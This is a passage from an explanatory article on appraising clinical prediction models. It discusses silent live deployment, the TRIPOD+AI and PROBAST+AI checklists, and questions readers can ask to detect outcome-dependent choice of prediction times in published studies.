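Live performance was almost the same as performance on old records. This is good evidence that the hospitals' systems delivered the data the models expected, but weaker evidence that the models gave useful warnings. By the day of discharge, a complication of the stay has usually already happened, so a prediction made then is closer to a summary, even though the researchers removed the most obvious diagnostic clues. Performance differed by 0.11 between admission and discharge, far more than any average difference between old and live data. Researchers who run a model live therefore still have to decide which of its predictions to score.

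The hospitals also stored the inputs of every prediction, so later researchers have a test set whose inputs are already fixed. Sun and colleagues used these logs to run each hospital's models on the other hospitals' patients, without installing anything. The average AUROC at discharge fell from 0.942 to 0.863.

Silent running takes time, especially for rare outcomes, and can't show whether patients benefit. Measuring benefit requires comparing patients whose clinicians see the predictions with patients whose clinicians don't.

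### What reporting and appraisal standards ask

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a paper on a prediction model should report, several of which concern time. Researchers should describe the model's users and its place in the patient's care (item 3b), and any treatments patients received and how the researchers handled them (6c). They should also report the outcome, its time horizon and when staff assessed it (8a), when staff measured the predictors (9b), and any differences between the training and test data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors (16).

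No item directly requires researchers to report how they chose the moment of prediction. A paper could satisfy item 9b by stating that its inputs came from 24 to 12 hours before sepsis. An attentive reader could then spot the problem, and Collins and colleagues say that their checklist is for reporting, not for judging quality.

PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging quality, has 18 questions about how researchers tested a model. A count-back study could get favourable answers to many of them. Nurses measured the heart rates without knowing the outcome (question 2.3). The inputs are of a kind that would be available when the model is used (2.4). The interval between inputs and outcome is a sensible 12 hours (3.4). No patient is in both the training and test sets, so there is no leakage of that kind (4.5).

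Assessors can best raise the objection in the tool's separate judgement of applicability, which covers whether the timing of the predictors matches the intended use. They could also raise it under question 1.3, on whether the choice of participants gives representative data, but the wording there refers to people rather than index times. A direct question about index times would make the error harder to miss.

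A poor rating doesn't necessarily mean that assessors noticed a problem with the index times, either. In *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the previous version of PROBAST to assess 47 intensive care studies and rated 44 at high risk of bias. Their stated criteria included validation, calibration and missing data, but not how each study chose its index times.

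### Questions to put to a published paper

Readers can often detect outcome-dependent indexing from the methods section and a few numbers.

1. When did the model run for patients who never had the event? This is usually the most revealing question. "At the same times as for everyone else" is a good answer. A random time, a matched time or a time before discharge suggests that the researchers counted back from the event in the cases.

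2. Does the paper measure the prediction time from admission or from the event? In the table compiled by Shi and colleagues, one model predicts "24 hours after ICU admission" and another "48, 36, 24, and 12 hours before AKI onset", where AKI is acute kidney injury. The second wording suggests counting back. Entries such as "3, 6, 9, and 12 hours" could mean either, so the reader has to check the methods.

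3. Is the lead time the same for every case? When a model runs on a schedule, it varies. If every warning came exactly 12 hours before the event, the researchers probably chose that interval themselves.

4. Could the hospital have applied every exclusion on the day? Minimum lengths of stay, complete follow-up and survival to discharge all depend on the future.

5. What share of the test rows is positive, and does it match the ward? Kidney injury affected between 3% and 85% of patients in the training data that Shi and colleagues reviewed. An unusually high share in a test set may come from a very sick group of patients, but it may also mean that the researchers removed most of the uneventful hours.

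6. Do the inputs reveal how the researchers cut the records? Total length of stay is a clear warning sign. Time since admission deserves suspicion if cases' records stop at the event and controls' records run to discharge.

7. Did a second hospital use the same index rule? If so, a similar score there says little about the rule, as in the asthma study.

8. How many false alarms would a ward hear each day, including those in patients who have the event much later? A study that kept only one moment per patient can't provide this number.
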